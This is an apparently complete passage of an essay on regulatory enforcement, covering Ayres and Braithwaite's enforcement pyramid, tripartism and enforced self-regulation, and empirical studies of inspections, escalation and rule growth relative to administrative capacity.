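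Ayres and Braithwaite predict from this that the harsher the ultimate sanction, the more of a regulator's work will take place at the persuasive base, as long as there are milder sanctions in between. Braithwaite (2014) later qualified this in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, arguing that violence at the peak can be counterproductive. This qualification will seldom matter for fines and licences.

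Firms' beliefs about sanctions may matter more than the sanctions themselves. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Keith Hawkins's study of British water-pollution inspectors, whose prosecutions led to very small fines. The inspectors talked about the humiliation of appearing in court, kept quiet about the size of the fines, and tried to make prosecution seem inevitable for anyone who held out. They were largely bluffing, so a firm willing to go to court could have destroyed their credibility.

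### Why one drastic sanction is not enough

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a legislature can leave a regulator nearly powerless by letting it close any firm that breaks the rules. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so severe that a regulator could justify it politically or morally only for the most extraordinary offences, and station owners know this.

They illustrate the problem with five offences, A to E, ordered from least to most serious, and a law that provides only two penalties. The public considers these penalties right for C and D but too harsh for A and B, so A and B go unpunished. The penalties are too lenient for E, so a bold enough firm may still profit from committing it even after being punished. The law needs at least three more sanctions to give the regulator an acceptable response to each offence.

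In *The regulatory state and beyond*, Scott calls a set of powers with a large gap above warnings a "broken pyramid". He suggests that it may be even worse than having no formal sanctions. British bodies without formal sanctions, such as the prisons inspectorate and the National Audit Office, at least used bad publicity as their top sanction. His example of a well-built pyramid is Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007, which lets the regulator escalate from education, advice and warnings to compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders, fixed payment notices and, at the top, prosecution.

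Graded sanctions also discourage delay. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed in 1985 that a firm may gain by holding out even when complying would cost it less than the eventual penalty. Negotiating postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. Suppose that complying costs a firm $1m a year and the regulator will impose a $5m fine only if talks fail. The firm can talk for a year, give in at the last moment and keep the $1m. If the regulator instead charges $100,000 for the first quarter of delay, $300,000 for the second and $900,000 for the third, the firm loses by holding out beyond the first quarter, because each quarter of delay saves it only $250,000. Ayres and Braithwaite add that the regulator can inspect the firm more often the longer it resists.

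The book's main statistical evidence is Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky's 1986 study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. One cluster of agencies had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, or even prosecuted. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licences, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig at huge cost. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns". The study showed that severe powers and mild enforcement do occur together, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not establish which of the 96 agencies were better at achieving their goals.

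Another explanation for the pattern is that an agency's only serious power may be too drastic to use. From outside, such an agency looks just like one whose threats are so credible that it doesn't need to carry them out. The Broadcasting Tribunal could be an example of either. It could put a station off the air, a sanction that Ayres and Braithwaite consider too severe for ordinary offences, and in 1987 its chairman called it "a toothless tiger" because of gaps in its legislation. Researchers would have to measure compliance to tell the two kinds of agency apart.

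### How punishment leads to more rules

Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that the length of a rulebook depends partly on how officials enforce the rules, though most arguments about few or many rules treat it as the legislature's choice. When inspectors punish readily, firms look for conduct that violates a rule's purpose but not its wording. The state responds with a more specific rule to close the loophole, and firms then look for loopholes in the new rule.

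For example, an agency might fine a firm for storing solvent in open drums. The firm moves the solvent to open tanks, which the rule doesn't mention, so the agency writes a rule about tanks. The firm then moves the solvent to a trailer, which neither rule covers. After several rounds the agency has rules for many kinds of container, but the solvent is still evaporating. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, this process produces a pile of rules that don't form a coherent whole, and it leads inspectors to concentrate on specific, visible breaches while neglecting the underlying problems.

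They argue that persuasion slows this growth because an inspector who has a working relationship with a firm can ask it to respect the purpose of a rule even where the wording has gaps. If they are right, a legislature that repeals half its rules but keeps punitive enforcement should expect the number of rules to grow again.

They support this mainly with earlier fieldwork by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan and by Braithwaite himself, and they do not compare how rulebooks grow under punitive and cooperative agencies. Detailed rules could also lead to punitive enforcement. An inspector with a long, detailed rulebook and little discretion will naturally cite whatever breach is easiest to prove, and Ayres and Braithwaite themselves say that narrow discretion produces inspectors who go by the book. Both effects may occur, and specific rules and punitive enforcement would then reinforce each other.

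### Firms that write their own rules

Enforced self-regulation is their proposal for getting specific rules without this accumulation. The law would require each company to write rules for its own circumstances, and the agency would approve them or send them back as too weak. The company would then pay for its own independent compliance group to carry out inspections. If management overruled the group, the group's head would have to report it to the agency or face criminal charges. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence, and government inspectors would spend most of their time checking that the compliance group was tough and independent.

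The main attraction is that companies have more capacity to inspect themselves than the government does. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, Braithwaite found that headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance notice. Company inspectors also know where to look and can use methods that officials can't. One quality manager secretly put understrength samples into the testing line to see whether his laboratory staff would report them.

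This scheme creates far more rules across the industry, because every firm has its own set. Each firm may have fewer to follow, however, because its rules need to cover only its own plant and it no longer has to obey a government rulebook alongside a company one. The agency has to read and approve all these rules, but Ayres and Braithwaite give some evidence that the work is manageable. Under an American mine safety law of 1977, officials approved about 600 requests in five years to replace a standard rule with an equally safe alternative. Each request took roughly three working days, so the work would have occupied fewer than two full-time officials over that period. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that approving thousands of complete sets of rules might cost more than it saves.

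In 1992 they knew of no example of the whole scheme, but parts of it existed. Airlines wrote operating procedures for new routes, which aviation authorities approved and enforced. Coal companies wrote plans for supporting mine roofs. After a roof fall killed a miner, a court sent an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to prison for 60 days for not following such a plan. American drug laboratories had to maintain internal quality units.

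The most obvious danger is that companies will write rules they can evade. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that company lawyers would study every clause more closely than any official would, and say they have no satisfactory answer except that firms evade every system. They expect evasion to be harder when the rules are simple and written for one firm. Small companies could not support an independent compliance group, so the state would still have to inspect them directly.

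### Public interest groups as a third party

Tit-for-tat works best when the same inspectors deal with the same firms for years and have discretion over how to respond. These conditions also make it easier for inspectors to adopt a firm's point of view or take its bribes. Governments usually guard against this *capture* by rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, but both measures also make cooperation harder.

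Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as the weight an agency gives to the firm's payoff alongside its own. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an uncaptured agency gets 0 if it tolerates cheating and 1 if it punishes. An agency that gives the firm's payoff a weight of one fifth gets 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 from tolerating cheating, the same as from punishing. Above one fifth, it stops retaliating, which removes the threat that tit-for-tat depends on.

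Some capture is beneficial in this model, because an agency that gives a little weight to the firm's costs stops making unreasonable demands on a firm that cooperates. With these payoffs, though, the weight must exceed two fifths to have that effect, and at a much lower weight the agency already stops punishing firms that cheat.

The proposed solution, *tripartism*, brings in a public interest group such as a union or an environmental organisation. The group gets all the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to sue or prosecute. In a factory, an elected union safety representative would accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting and receive the report, and could start enforcement proceedings if the inspector did nothing. A firm that wanted to cheat safely would have to win over the group as well as the regulator. If there were three groups, each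 as hard to win over as the agency, the firm would have to spend four times as much on lobbying for the same gain. To stop groups from selling out, the proposal has them face rivals who can take their place.

A group might also be too zealous and attack firms that are cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups pursue symbolic victories when they are excluded from the real decisions, and would behave more reasonably if included. They cite the powerful Australian and Swedish union federations, which generally preferred cooperation. But those federations had unusual political standing, and a small campaigning group that relies on donations may still gain more from conflict.

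### Where tit-for-tat breaks down

Ayres and Braithwaite recognise two cases in which starting with persuasion fails. The first is a one-off encounter, such as a foreign trader's single dealing with a customs service. The regulator will not deal with the firm again, so the prospect of later punishment cannot deter a firm that cares only about profit. They doubt that the state has the resources to punish everyone in such cases, and would punish only the most serious offences. The second case is a firm that acts irrationally. Regulators told Braithwaite about nursing-home owners who resented government so much that they let it close them down rather than obey. Fines are useless against such owners, which is one reason the pyramid needs to include licence revocation.

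Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, add several more, drawing partly on about fifty interviews at the British environment department. They argue that a regulator may have to go straight to the upper layers when a risk is potentially catastrophic, because tit-for-tat responds only after the other side has cheated once, and a single violation could be enough to cause the catastrophe. Regulators may also lack the sanctions that the pyramid requires, or the political support to use them. Several agencies often share responsibility for one problem. In England the department, local authorities and the police all dealt with illegal waste dumping, so a firm might not know whose warning to take seriously.

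They also report Karen Yeung's objection that the pyramid can be unfair. Because the response depends on the firm's attitude, a firm that causes great harm but cooperates may get advice, while one that stubbornly commits a minor breach gets a heavy penalty. Scott thinks regulators can partly address this concern by publishing their enforcement policies and practices, so that firms can at least predict how officials will treat them.

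Braithwaite has since changed the theory to meet some of these points. As Baldwin and Black describe it, he still wants regulators to begin with negotiation, but lets them choose the next step according to the kind of firm. Well-meaning firms get more negotiation, calculating firms get deterrence, and incompetent or irrational ones lose their licences. This is more efficient if the regulator judges firms correctly, but it gives up some of the advantage of the original theory, which did not require regulators to judge them.

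### The pyramid and detection

The pyramid only begins to work once somebody has found a violation. For a regulator with many rules and few inspectors, this is the most important objection to it. In a working-paper version of their article, Baldwin and Black (2007) wrote that existing theories of enforcement "say little about how to design inspection strategies, or how to detect non-compliance". Their example is fishing. Boats move around and can land their catch at many places, and inspectors see only a very small proportion of landings. The quota system therefore relies on what crews report, and many report less than they catch, so fisheries officers may rarely have occasion to use even a perfect set of escalating sanctions.

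A small change to Scholz's game shows how serious this is. Suppose the regulator notices cheating with probability *q* instead of always. Cheating for one round still gains the firm *T* − *R*, but now it brings punishment only some of the time, so the second condition becomes

δ × *q* × (*R* − *S*) ≥ *T* − *R*

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, the regulator has to detect at least 74% of cheating. If it detects only 5%, like the agency with 200 rules and 1,000 checks, the punishment has to be about fifteen times as large. This is the same trade-off between detection and punishment as in the expected penalty. Moving up the pyramid can increase the penalty, but only for firms that are caught.

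The objection is more justified against the pyramid than against the rest of the book. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors who act as friendly persuaders learn far more than those who act as police, and that inspectors in American and Australian nursing homes rarely finished an inspection without a useful tip from staff. Union representatives and internal compliance groups would also find violations. These sources could raise detection considerably in a workplace where many people know what is going on. They help less where everyone who could report a violation profits from it, as on a fishing boat.

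### What the pyramid's popularity cost

Most regulators and scholars who took up responsive regulation took up only the pyramid. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) suggests that practitioners liked it because it gave theoretical support to the professional autonomy they wanted. Scholars liked it because it offered a practical way to improve regulation that fitted the prevailing wish to keep the regulation of capitalism out of politics. As a result, Mascini argues, the literature neglected the normative questions about regulating capitalist economies that were central for Ayres and Braithwaite.

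In *Relational republican regulation*, Braithwaite (2013) replied to criticisms made in the same journal issue and accepted several of them. He maintained that regulation tends towards tyranny unless it is explicitly committed to reducing domination, meaning some people's power to control others. He agreed that he and Ayres had not given this side of the argument enough prominence in their later writing. He defended the core of the theory as a search for strategies that make regulation depend more on relationships when it matters, and thought this possible even in taxation, where 99% of routine work involves no face-to-face meeting.

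The summary on John Braithwaite's website now begins with tripartism and treats flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid. It also adds a pyramid of supports, which regulators use to encourage the best firms to exceed the standard and then pull the others up towards them. An agency that copies only the ladder of sanctions leaves out the groups that Ayres and Braithwaite relied on to prevent capture, which include some of the people most likely to report a violation.

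## What tests of inspection and escalation have found

Researchers have tested two claims behind the enforcement pyramid, that inspecting firms changes what they do and that a regulator gets more compliance with less punishment if it reserves heavy penalties for firms that keep violating. The evidence on inspections is stronger because some agencies have chosen workplaces to inspect by lottery, which makes it much easier to separate the effect of an inspection from the reasons for it.

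### Random inspections of American workplaces

In California, safety inspectors chose some workplaces in high-injury industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26%. By these figures, the average claim cost about 18% less, which suggests that inspections reduced serious injuries the most. Sales, payroll, employment and credit ratings did not change detectably, and inspected firms were no more likely to close.

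The study's main weakness is its comparison group. The researchers did not have the list from which inspectors had drawn names, so they compared the inspected firms with similar firms in the same industry and region. Some of those firms may have been drawn in the lottery but not visited because an inspector decided not to go. For this reason, the US Department of Labor classes the study as non-experimental and rates its evidence for a causal effect as moderate. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) had likened the analysis to that of a clinical trial. That slightly overstates its strength, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

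The same three researchers later studied a programme in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, used a true lottery to choose many of its inspections each year. The programme covered workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the research's funder, Arnold Ventures, gives the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being placed on the inspection list reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3% over four years, though the result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

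That figure probably understates the effect of an inspection. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces on the list and visited 24% of the comparison group within the next three years. Counting only the workplaces they reached raises the estimate to 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection, but does not correct for the visits to the comparison group. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, or 9%. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so preventing a serious injury cost roughly $4,250 on the lower estimate and $1,400 on the higher one.

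OSHA has hundreds of safety and health standards, but it and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of American workplaces a year. Under the maxim, these count as many thinly enforced rules. Inspections still prevented injuries, presumably in part because one inspection can cover many standards. We cannot tell from the lotteries whether inspections would have prevented more injuries if there had been fewer standards to check.

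Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict how many injuries an inspection would avert at each workplace. They estimated that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where the predicted benefit was largest. Inspecting those where it expected the most injuries would have done nearly as well. In practice the gain might be smaller, since a workplace that knew it was off the list could become careless. Even so, OSHA could apparently have averted many more injuries with the same number of inspections, without repealing any rules.

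### What one press release did to the neighbours

An inspection of one firm can also change the behaviour of others, if they hear about it. In 2009 OSHA standardised a policy of sending press releases about serious violators to local newspapers and the trade press. It issued one if the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A workplace with penalties just above the cutoff is probably much like one just below it, but only the first gets the publicity. OSHA kept the cutoff internal, so firms could not easily keep their penalties below it on purpose.

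*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to measure how press releases affected other workplaces. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, and injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much.

The exact number of inspections equivalent to one press release is uncertain, because it depends a good deal on the conversion method. A draft of the paper (Johnson 2017) gave a conservative figure of at least 40, which would still be a remarkable effect for one press release. The design also measures the effect of publicising violators near the cutoff, which may differ from the effect of publicising a trivial breach or a disaster.

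The neighbours may have improved because managers concluded that OSHA was more likely to catch them than they had thought, which would be a gain in enforcement credibility. Or managers may have feared what their own workers would do with bad publicity. The geography favours the second explanation. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces improved substantially where unions were strong and not at all where they were weak. If managers had only become more afraid of inspectors, the weak-union areas should have improved as well.

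This gives some support to Ayres and Braithwaite's case for bringing unions into enforcement. The unions here had no special role in enforcement, but publicity seems to have worked only where someone besides the regulator could punish the violator. A regulator that publishes violations to save on inspections therefore needs to ask who will read about them and what those people can do.

### Why extra inspections did little in Gujarat

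A third lottery had a much less encouraging result. The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution limits and too few inspectors. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment on 960 heavily polluting plants, which the state's Pollution Control Board agreed to. The researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to receive extra inspections and left 479 under the board's usual practice. Each plant in the first group was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year.

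The programme more than doubled the number of inspections, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance rose only slightly. On Becker's model, it should have risen noticeably.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. The experiment assigned these visits at random, and inspectors found fewer extreme violators on them than on the visits the board chose. On its own, the board inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to pollute most. The researchers estimate that an inspection chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

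The small effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment, while the threefold difference comes from simulations with an economic model fitted to the experiment. The model also implies that the board knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would cut emissions further. So even poorly informed discretion did much better than chance. This matters because reformers often want to take discretion away from inspectors, understandably, since an official who decides whom to visit can choose to leave some firms alone.

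Random inspections worked in American workplaces but hardly at all in Gujarat, perhaps partly because OSHA's lottery covered only workplaces that already had bad records. The sanctions also differ. An OSHA inspector issues a citation and calculates a penalty for each violation she observes. In Gujarat, national laws let the regulator close a plant, cut off its utilities or force it to install equipment. Moderate polluters may have doubted that the regulator would use such drastic powers on them, as Ayres and Braithwaite would predict. The Gujarat experiment did not vary the sanctions, so it cannot confirm this.

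### Heavier penalties for repeat polluters

Under the American Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency classes serious and repeat offenders as *high priority violators*, who face more frequent inspections and higher fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, describe a Texas oil refinery that entered this class in 2011, after a closed valve led to a leak of benzene and other pollutants. The next year, it was fined double for a small release of a kind it had had before. The heavier fines continued until it made two investments in pollution control, and it returned to ordinary treatment in 2013.

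The agency's policy closely resembles Harrington's two-group scheme. To find out how much it achieves across the country, Blundell and colleagues assembled over 2.3 million quarterly records from 2007 to 2013, covering nearly all plants in the most polluting industries. Because they could not experiment on the policy, they used the plants' investment decisions to infer what fines, inspections and high-priority status cost them, then simulated how the same plants would behave under other policies.

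In the simpler of the two models, each quarter in the high-priority class burdens the average plant as much as a $10,900 fine would, in addition to any actual fines. Investing in pollution control burdens it as much as a $480,000 fine. High-priority status alone would therefore take eleven years to outweigh one investment, so it presumably leads plants to invest only in combination with the heavier fines and inspections.

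In the version published in 2020, Blundell and colleagues found that if the agency charged all violators alike and collected the same total in fines, damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To hold the damage constant without escalation, it would have to collect more than six times as much in fines. The working paper also simulated fines that rise more steeply for high priority violators, but this made only a small difference, far less than having some escalation in the first place.

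These numbers depend on the model, which assumes that plants weigh future costs and benefits consistently. It also holds fixed the way the regulator would react to a changed situation, because the study did not try to work out what the agency wants. A real agency with many more persistent violators might change its inspections in ways the simulation leaves out. The study also tests only one side of responsive regulation, since plants in the model respond to money and trouble but not to whether the inspector is friendly. The finding that escalation works on such plants supports Scholz's half of the theory but is not evidence about Braithwaite's nursing-home managers.

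### How firms see the regulator

Evidence on managers' attitudes comes from surveys and fieldwork, where the results are more mixed. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked Australian businesses how the country's competition regulator had reacted to them during an investigation and how they had reacted in turn. They found little evidence that tit-for-tat happened. Where it did, it seemed to have a small effect on firms' behaviour but none on their attitudes. They also tested a version of the theory based on restorative justice, which puts more weight on dialogue and repairing harm. This version had a clearer effect on attitudes but none on behaviour.

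A survey can provide little evidence about how well tit-for-tat works if it rarely occurs. The finding is a more serious problem for anyone who expects an agency to follow the pyramid because its policy documents include it.

Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, analysed another part of the same survey, which 999 large businesses answered in 2004 and 2005. Allan Fels, who was famous for publicising his cases, had just left as chairman of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. Business critics complained of trial by media and said he was destroying their goodwill, while Fels thought firms had to fear the regulator. Both sides were partly right. Firms that saw the commission as a threat did somewhat more to manage their compliance. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair did more still and had better attitudes towards the law, but only a minority saw it that way.

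This relationship may not be causal, since a firm that already takes compliance seriously may have had easier dealings with the commission and think it fair for that reason. The answers are also self-reported. Parker and Nielsen thought that a firm's resources and management style probably explained more of its compliance than its opinion of the regulator did.

Fieldwork in the Netherlands shows how a responsive policy can go wrong when inspectors apply it. The Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority had adopted the slogan "hard where necessary, soft where possible". Mascini and van Wijk studied it through observation, interviews and a questionnaire. Their first report, *'Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo'* (2008), draws on visits by 17 inspectors to 106 businesses.

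The inspectors disagreed about what the policy required. In an exercise, 23 of them read the same cases, and for one case they chose eleven different responses, from two warnings to more than €2,000 in fines. One team imposed a fine in 86% of cases and the other in 26%. The teams differed in the same way in the field. At a summer festival, one team fined stall after stall while the other gave advice across the grounds. One restaurant owner greeted an inspector by asking which team he was from. The teams also disagreed on whether Peking duck is a perishable food that must be refrigerated.

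The duck problem came from the rule as well as the inspectors. The rule was so unclear that one of the strict inspectors avoided restaurants that served the dish. A firm facing an enforcement pyramid has to know what counts as a violation before it can cooperate, and a vague requirement leaves each inspector to decide that.

Firms also took inspectors to be harsher than the inspectors meant to be. One visit to a snack bar was almost sociable until the owner was fined over a temperature reading and railed against the authority and the rule of law. At a fish restaurant, an inspector who had chatted pleasantly throughout said that the cold store smelled, and the owner protested that fish just smells that way. Mascini and van Wijk (2009) concluded in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* that inspectors therefore cannot control the resentment that the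 pyramid is meant to avoid.

This research did not measure whether the strict team or the lenient one got better compliance. It covers one authority and many small businesses, some of whose owners spoke little Dutch. One supermarket owner nodded at an inspector's advice, but it became clear the next day that the owner had understood none of it. A large company with a compliance department would understand what the inspector wanted, though it might well resent the warning just as much.

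May and Wood's study of building inspectors, *At the Regulatory Front Lines* (2003), distinguished a formalistic style, in which an inspector applies the rules strictly and uniformly, from a facilitative one, which is friendly and forgiving. Yee, Tang and Lo (2014), in *Regulatory Compliance When the Rule of Law is Weak*, explain that either can help, because strictness persuades firms that everyone gets the same treatment and friendliness builds trust. But May and Wood also found that greater formality can "backfire once a certain threshold of formalism has been reached" (quoted in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)*). An inspector escalating up the enforcement pyramid may not know where that threshold is until after passing it.

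Yee and colleagues surveyed and interviewed Hong Kong-owned manufacturers in Guangdong, in southern China, where environmental rules were often vague and local officials enforced them inconsistently. The firms paid less attention to the law than to what officials seemed to want. They took basic environmental measures to avoid punishment, and more ambitious ones to protect themselves against arbitrary demands. Regulatory Frontlines warns that firms in such a setting may mistake a reasonable and friendly regulator for a weak one they can manipulate, so officials may need to "go hard, go early".

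The Guangdong survey is limited by self-reporting and covers only foreign-linked firms in one region, but it suggests that persuasion depends on firms already taking the law seriously. In *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, Gezelius (2019) makes the related theoretical argument that tit-for-tat works best where people think the law is morally right and that breaking it is wrong.

### Does responsive regulation work on balance?

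In a 2020 systematic review, Jeroen van der Heijden found that only 30 of more than 1,000 articles citing Ayres and Braithwaite's book had directly measured how well their approach, responsive regulation, performed. These articles covered 24 separate cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the result depended on how officials carried it out.

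Eight favourable results out of fourteen are no evidence of a general advantage. A fair coin tossed fourteen times comes up heads at least eight times in about 40% of trials. The count also gives a large, careful study no more weight than a small one, and in half of the favourable cases nobody had quantified the improvement. Many of the studies examined a policy within five years of its introduction, which may have been too soon. Still, the approach can produce gains that matter, such as higher tax revenue in Florida and energy savings among Chinese firms.

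Some of the failures in the review came from not finding or choosing the right cases. Inspectors pursued easy cases and avoided hard ones. Outside groups tended to report conspicuous breaches that posed little risk, which left the agency less time for dangerous ones that nobody could see from outside. Firms under enforced self-regulation sometimes had all the required procedures on paper but did not use them. In those cases, closer monitoring did more than the threat of a heavy sanction.

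Schell-Busey and colleagues' *What Works?* (2016), a meta-analysis of research on deterring corporate crime, gives the theory somewhat more support. It found the most consistent deterrent effect where authorities combined several kinds of intervention, while single measures tended to have weak or uneven effects. That fits a regulator with many levels of response better than one that relies on a single sanction, but it does not show that the regulator should move through those levels in order.

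The best-supported part of the theory is that regulators should treat firms according to their records, and the Clean Air Act study suggests that doing so can greatly reduce the need for punishment. There is also decent evidence that firms respond to a regulator they see as strong and fair. The advice to begin with persuasion has weaker support, since none of these studies randomly assigned similar firms to friendly or strict inspectors. The number of steps on the ladder and the severity of each are mostly matters of judgement. *Responsive regulation and enforcement pyramid between theory and evidence* found that inspectors have much more trouble judging how severe a proportionate measure should be than the theory suggests.

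Hardly any of this research varies the number of rules. OSHA's standards were the same for workplaces whether or not it drew them in the lottery, and the plants in Gujarat had the same pollution limits whether or not they got extra inspections. The studies can therefore support the maxim's preference for reliable enforcement, but not its preference for fewer rules. The closest evidence on the number of rules comes from Guangdong, where firms that had less difficulty understanding the regulations did more for the environment. Either fewer or clearer rules might make regulations easier to understand. To separate the two effects, a regulator would have to suspend some of its rules for a random group of firms, keep inspectors' hours the same, and count accidents as well as violations, since violations could fall simply because fewer rules applied.

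## What happens when rules outgrow the people who apply them

For decades, governments have added rules without adding inspectors. *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* (Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average number of environmental policy measures in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, quadrupled between the 1980s and the 2010s, while the capacity to carry them out mostly stagnated or declined slightly. Politicians' incentives probably explain much of the mismatch. Ministers get credit immediately for announcing a new policy, but if they pay for more inspectors, an old policy may improve without voters knowing whom to thank.

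The result can be *empty rule growth*, in which governments add rules they lack the capacity to implement. Limberg, Steinebach and colleagues (2020), in *The more the better?*, argue that this does harm in two ways. Officials may apply a new rule badly or ignore it, so the legislature gains little by passing it. Or they may take time away from older rules to apply the new one, in which case even a sensible new rule can make things worse overall.

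### Rule growth in thirteen countries

Limberg and colleagues tested the idea on environmental policy in Switzerland and twelve members of the European Union from 1980 to 2010. To measure the rule stock, they drew up a grid crossing 48 targets, such as sulphur dioxide in the air, lead in petrol and native forests, with 13 types of instrument, such as bans, standards and taxes. A country fills a box if its national law uses that instrument on that target, and its score is the share of boxes filled. France had filled 10 of the 624 boxes in 1980 and 113 by 2005, so its score rose from 0.016 to 0.181.

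They compared these scores with an index of environmental performance that combines 11 indicators of waste, air pollution and water pollution. The initial correlation between more rules and a better environment disappeared once the researchers allowed for a trend common to all these countries, in which rulebooks were growing while the environment was improving. There was still no relationship when they also allowed for fixed differences between countries and for changes in wealth, energy use and the government's ideology.

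They then asked whether the effect of new rules depended on capacity, which they measured in two ways. One measure covers the state's general capacity, including its resources and the skill of its officials. The other covers environmental institutions, such as a dedicated ministry or agency. On both measures, rule growth was associated with better environmental performance only where capacity was high enough. Where environmental institutions were weakest, more rules were associated with worse performance, although the study had few such observations.

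The lack of an average effect is weaker evidence than it looks. Governments may add rules because the environment is getting worse, which would hide any benefit the rules bring. Limberg and colleagues tried to address this by isolating the differences in rule-making that came from institutional limits on what governments can do, and they still found no general effect. Their method works only if those limits affect pollution in no other way, which is hard to be sure of.

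The measures are also crude. A weak standard counts the same as a strict one, and the grid leaves out regional and local law. Neither capacity measure simply counts inspectors, and countries score higher on the environmental one if they have certain laws, such as one on access to environmental information. Limberg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say at what point adding another rule starts to do harm.

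Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues compared the size of each country's stock of environmental and social policies with its administrative capacity, in 21 countries from 1976 to 2018, and scored the gap between the two. In environmental policy, Italy had the widest average gap, at 1.97, and Norway the narrowest, at −1.65. Once the gap reached about 1, additional policies were largely ineffective. But a legislature could not use this figure to decide when to stop adding policies, because the scale only measures a country against the sample average, and a gap of 1 does not correspond to any particular number of rules per inspector.

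The main finding is that the gap is smaller in countries where the ministry that writes a policy also has to answer for it and pay for carrying it out, and where the officials who will apply the policy have a say in writing it. In social policy, moving from the weakest to the strongest such arrangement cut the expected gap from 1.6 to 0.1. In environmental policy the cut was smaller, from 0.1 to −0.4, and came mainly from extra resources for the implementing agencies, with little reduction in the number of policies. Governments can apparently narrow the gap without reducing the number of rules, provided that a ministry cannot easily pass a rule and leave others to find the staff to apply it.

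### Policy triage and the Acid Rain Program

An agency with more work than it can do has to choose what to neglect. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage*, call this *policy triage*. They judge its severity by how often an agency does it and how much it gives up. Postponing some site visits during a flood is mild triage, while routinely leaving a whole class of permits unchecked is severe.

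Knill and colleagues treat all triage as a failure of implementation. That seems too harsh, since the regulator in the ten-firm example got more compliance by checking ten of its rules and ignoring the rest. The results of triage depend heavily on how the agency sets its priorities. It might put the most harmful violations first, which is close to the best strategy in the economic models. But Knill and colleagues point out that an agency may also favour simple tasks, its oldest duties, or whatever is politically prominent that year. An agency that does the simple cases first can report many inspections while preventing little harm.

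The best evidence that new rules draw effort away from old ones comes from the Acid Rain Program, which the US Congress created in 1990 to cut emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants. Phase 1 began in 1995 and covered 263 combustion units, mostly at the largest and dirtiest plants. These units were in only six of the Environmental Protection Agency's ten regions, so the other four had no plants in the programme until Phase 2 began in 2000. Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2025), in *Administrative overload and policy triage*, used this delay to study inspections of industrial plants that the programme did not cover. If the new work displaced old work, those inspections should have fallen in the six regions and not in the other four.

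Inspections did fall, and the drop was statistically significant. A draft of *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage* (2024), which follows 4,338 plants from 1990 to 2001, gives its size. Before 1995, a plant's chance of a federal inspection in a given year followed nearly the same path in both groups of regions. By the third year after the launch, that chance had fallen by 22.6 percent in the Phase 1 regions relative to the others. The figure probably means percentage points, as in a fall from 50% to about 27%, because the study records only whether a plant had an inspection that year. The draft describes the drop as one plant in five no longer getting the inspections it used to get.

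Several details fit the overload explanation. Staff numbers had not grown noticeably faster in the Phase 1 regions. Inspectors visited plants less often, and although they reviewed slightly more documents from the office, the increase did not make up for the lost visits. State and local inspectors did not step in either. The difference between the regions disappeared around the time Phase 2 gave all of them the same work. It had begun to shrink a year earlier, which Kaplaner and colleagues attribute to preparation.

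The study's weak point is that the programme started region by region, and there are only ten regions. Phase 1 mostly affected the Northeast and Midwest, so if something else changed there in the mid-1990s, such as old factories closing, that could explain the fall in inspections. By the draft's calculation, such a change would have to be at least as large as the biggest one before 1995 to cancel the result, so the finding is fairly robust, though the possibility remains. The study also measured inspections, not pollution. Plants that lost an inspection may have polluted no more than before, in which case the programme may still have been worth it.

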